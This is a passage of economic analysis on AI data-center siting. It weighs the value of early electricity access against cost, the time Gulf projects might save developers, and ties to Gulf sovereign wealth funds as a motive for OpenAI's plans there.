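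For the same reason, getting power early is worth much more than getting it cheaply. Paying double the American electricity price for five years would cost a developer an extra $3 billion per gigawatt. If that let it open a year earlier, it would gain a year's use of a campus that normally costs $8.5 billion a year. That is a good deal if the developer can't get the capacity another way. xAI made a similar choice when it rented gas turbines for Colossus 2 instead of waiting for the grid.

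The Gulf's strongest selling point is therefore the one to three years it might save a developer whose American project is delayed by a dispute over a power line. A company that already has a powered American site would gain little. Before moving its largest training run, a developer would also want a block of several hundred megawatts to itself, and chips whose import permission did not depend on G42's April 2027 deadline.

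Access to investors may explain the Gulf projects better than electricity does. Epoch AI suggests that companies plan data centers there partly to build ties with sovereign wealth funds. OpenAI has a clear interest in such ties, because funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a $20 to 30 billion financing round in November 2026. Serving Emirati users from Abu Dhabi may be enough to maintain those ties, so OpenAI could raise money in the Gulf and still do its largest training runs in the United States.
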